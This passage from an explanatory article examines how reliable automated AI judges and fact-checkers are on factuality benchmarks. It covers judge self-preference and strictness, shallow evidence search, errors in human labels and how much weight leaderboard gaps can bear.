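| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| o1-preview | 69.2 | 50.1 | 65.3 |

Claude was the only judge that scored Claude higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. That result may be partly luck, because on the private half it scored Gemini 1.5 Flash higher, 85.1 to 82.2.

Differences in strictness were larger than the favouritism. GPT-4o gave its own answers a lower score than the other two judges did, because it graded every model more strictly. Averaging several judges' scores evens out these differences, as long as every judge grades every model.

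The current version of Grounding averages scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so Google and OpenAI each have a judge on the panel, while Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, do not. The test of answers from memory uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and the search test uses only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Relying on a single judge is less of a concern in these two tests, because comparing a short answer with a key leaves little room for favouritism. For the memory test, the researchers also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same.

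### Evidence that the checker didn't find

A checker can label a true claim "unsupported" because its search was too shallow. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims from long research reports that some AI systems write after searching the web. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the checker SAFE was 55.9% accurate and another, VeriScore, was 52.5% accurate. About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that labeled every claim "supported" would have been more accurate than either.

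SAFE correctly identified only 41% of the supported claims. It uses the short extracts that a search engine returns, but the evidence for a scientific claim is often spread through a whole paper. Huang and colleagues' checker searches for documents, summarises them and generates follow-up questions about the details. It was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% accurate with GPT-5.

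That lead may be so large partly because experts revised the labels after seeing this same checker's verdicts and reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a test to a checker's style. Even so, SAFE performed badly enough that it would be a poor choice for this kind of report.

### When people get it wrong

Researchers validate automated judges against human labels, which are often wrong. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge, let them choose reports in their own fields and told them to expect hidden test claims. Most of these claims contained planted errors, and the specialists judged 60.8% of them correctly. After they had reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable checkers over three rounds, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. People seem to be much better at settling a dispute about a difficult claim than at checking it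 from scratch.

Faulty labels make good checkers look less accurate than they are. On Factcheck-Bench, an older set of claims, Huang and colleagues' checker agreed with the labels 82% of the time. When people re-examined the disagreements without knowing which verdict was the checker's and which was the label, its estimated accuracy rose to 93%, so more than half of its apparent mistakes came from problems with the labels.

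People can also be too lenient with long answers. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined summaries that people had labeled faithful in four datasets where one unsupported sentence should fail the whole summary. In one dataset, 40% of these summaries contained a sentence that all five judge models had flagged. In the others, 2%, 7% and 14% did. A person reviewed 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

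Raters often seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. On two of the datasets, human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five. If raters do average, a judge that also averages will agree with them more often than one that follows the strict rule, and an evaluator who picks the judge with the highest agreement will pick the wrong one.

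Some disagreements come from how the categories are defined rather than from mistakes. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two people sorted 178 faulty comments from peer reviews by whether the fault was a factual error, a matter of judgement or unclear, and they disagreed on 38. A more capable judge model can't settle such cases unless someone first decides where the boundaries between the categories lie.

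### Which gaps on a leaderboard are real

Suppose a judge passes a share $t$ of good answers and a share $f$ of bad ones. If a model's true share of good answers is $p$, its expected score is

$$s = f + (t - f)\,p$$

For the two current Grounding judges, the average $t$ is 0.78 and the average $f$ is 0.42. A true difference of ten points between two models would appear as 3.6 points. If the judges erred at the same rates on every model's answers, their errors would shrink the gaps between models but wouldn't reverse them.

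Judges don't seem to be that consistent. By this formula, even a model with no good answers would score 42%, yet o3 scored 36% and o4-mini 29%. The check for evasive answers may explain some of this, but the error rates probably also differ from model to model. That makes it impossible to work back from a published score to the true one, and a small gap between two models' scores could come entirely from the judge's errors.

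The Grounding leaderboard gives margins of about ±2 points for most models. These presumably allow for the choice of questions but not the choice of judge, which can matter more. In the table of self-graded answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 9.3 points behind Gemini 1.5 Flash with one judge and 2.8 points ahead with another. A lead of less than about ten points on Grounding is therefore weak evidence, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. The 33-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 is much stronger evidence. So was the gap in the first version between o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with o1-preview at least 19 points behind under every judge.

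Small differences between models' scores are more reliable on the memory and search tests, where the judge has an answer key. Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead comes from those two tests, so it is probably real. The 0.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the overall score is too small to show which is better.

Very low error rates need care because the grader's own mistakes can be larger than the differences between models. If a grader wrongly flagged one true claim in a hundred, a perfect model would appear to have an error rate of 1%. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 differ by only three incorrect claims in a thousand.

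Judges seem to handle relevance least reliably of the four tests. The three models that judged the first version of FACTS Grounding were worse at detecting evasive answers than unsupported ones. Each of the eight judges in Leung and colleagues' study also had a lower kappa for relevance (0.32 to 0.64) than for factual support (0.58 to 0.70). This evidence is indirect, because the FACTS check also covers vagueness, and Leung and colleagues asked whether a cited source was relevant to a claim, not whether an answer was relevant to a question.

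Automated judges have trouble partly because relevance is hard to define. When Leung and colleagues had six models label their test set, the models disagreed on 263 decisions about relevance and 115 about factual support. They disagreed most often about sources that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. One altered claim wrongly describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum, and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is relevant, but the instructions for judging relevance also asked whether the source provided "supporting information", so a judge could reasonably have answered either way.
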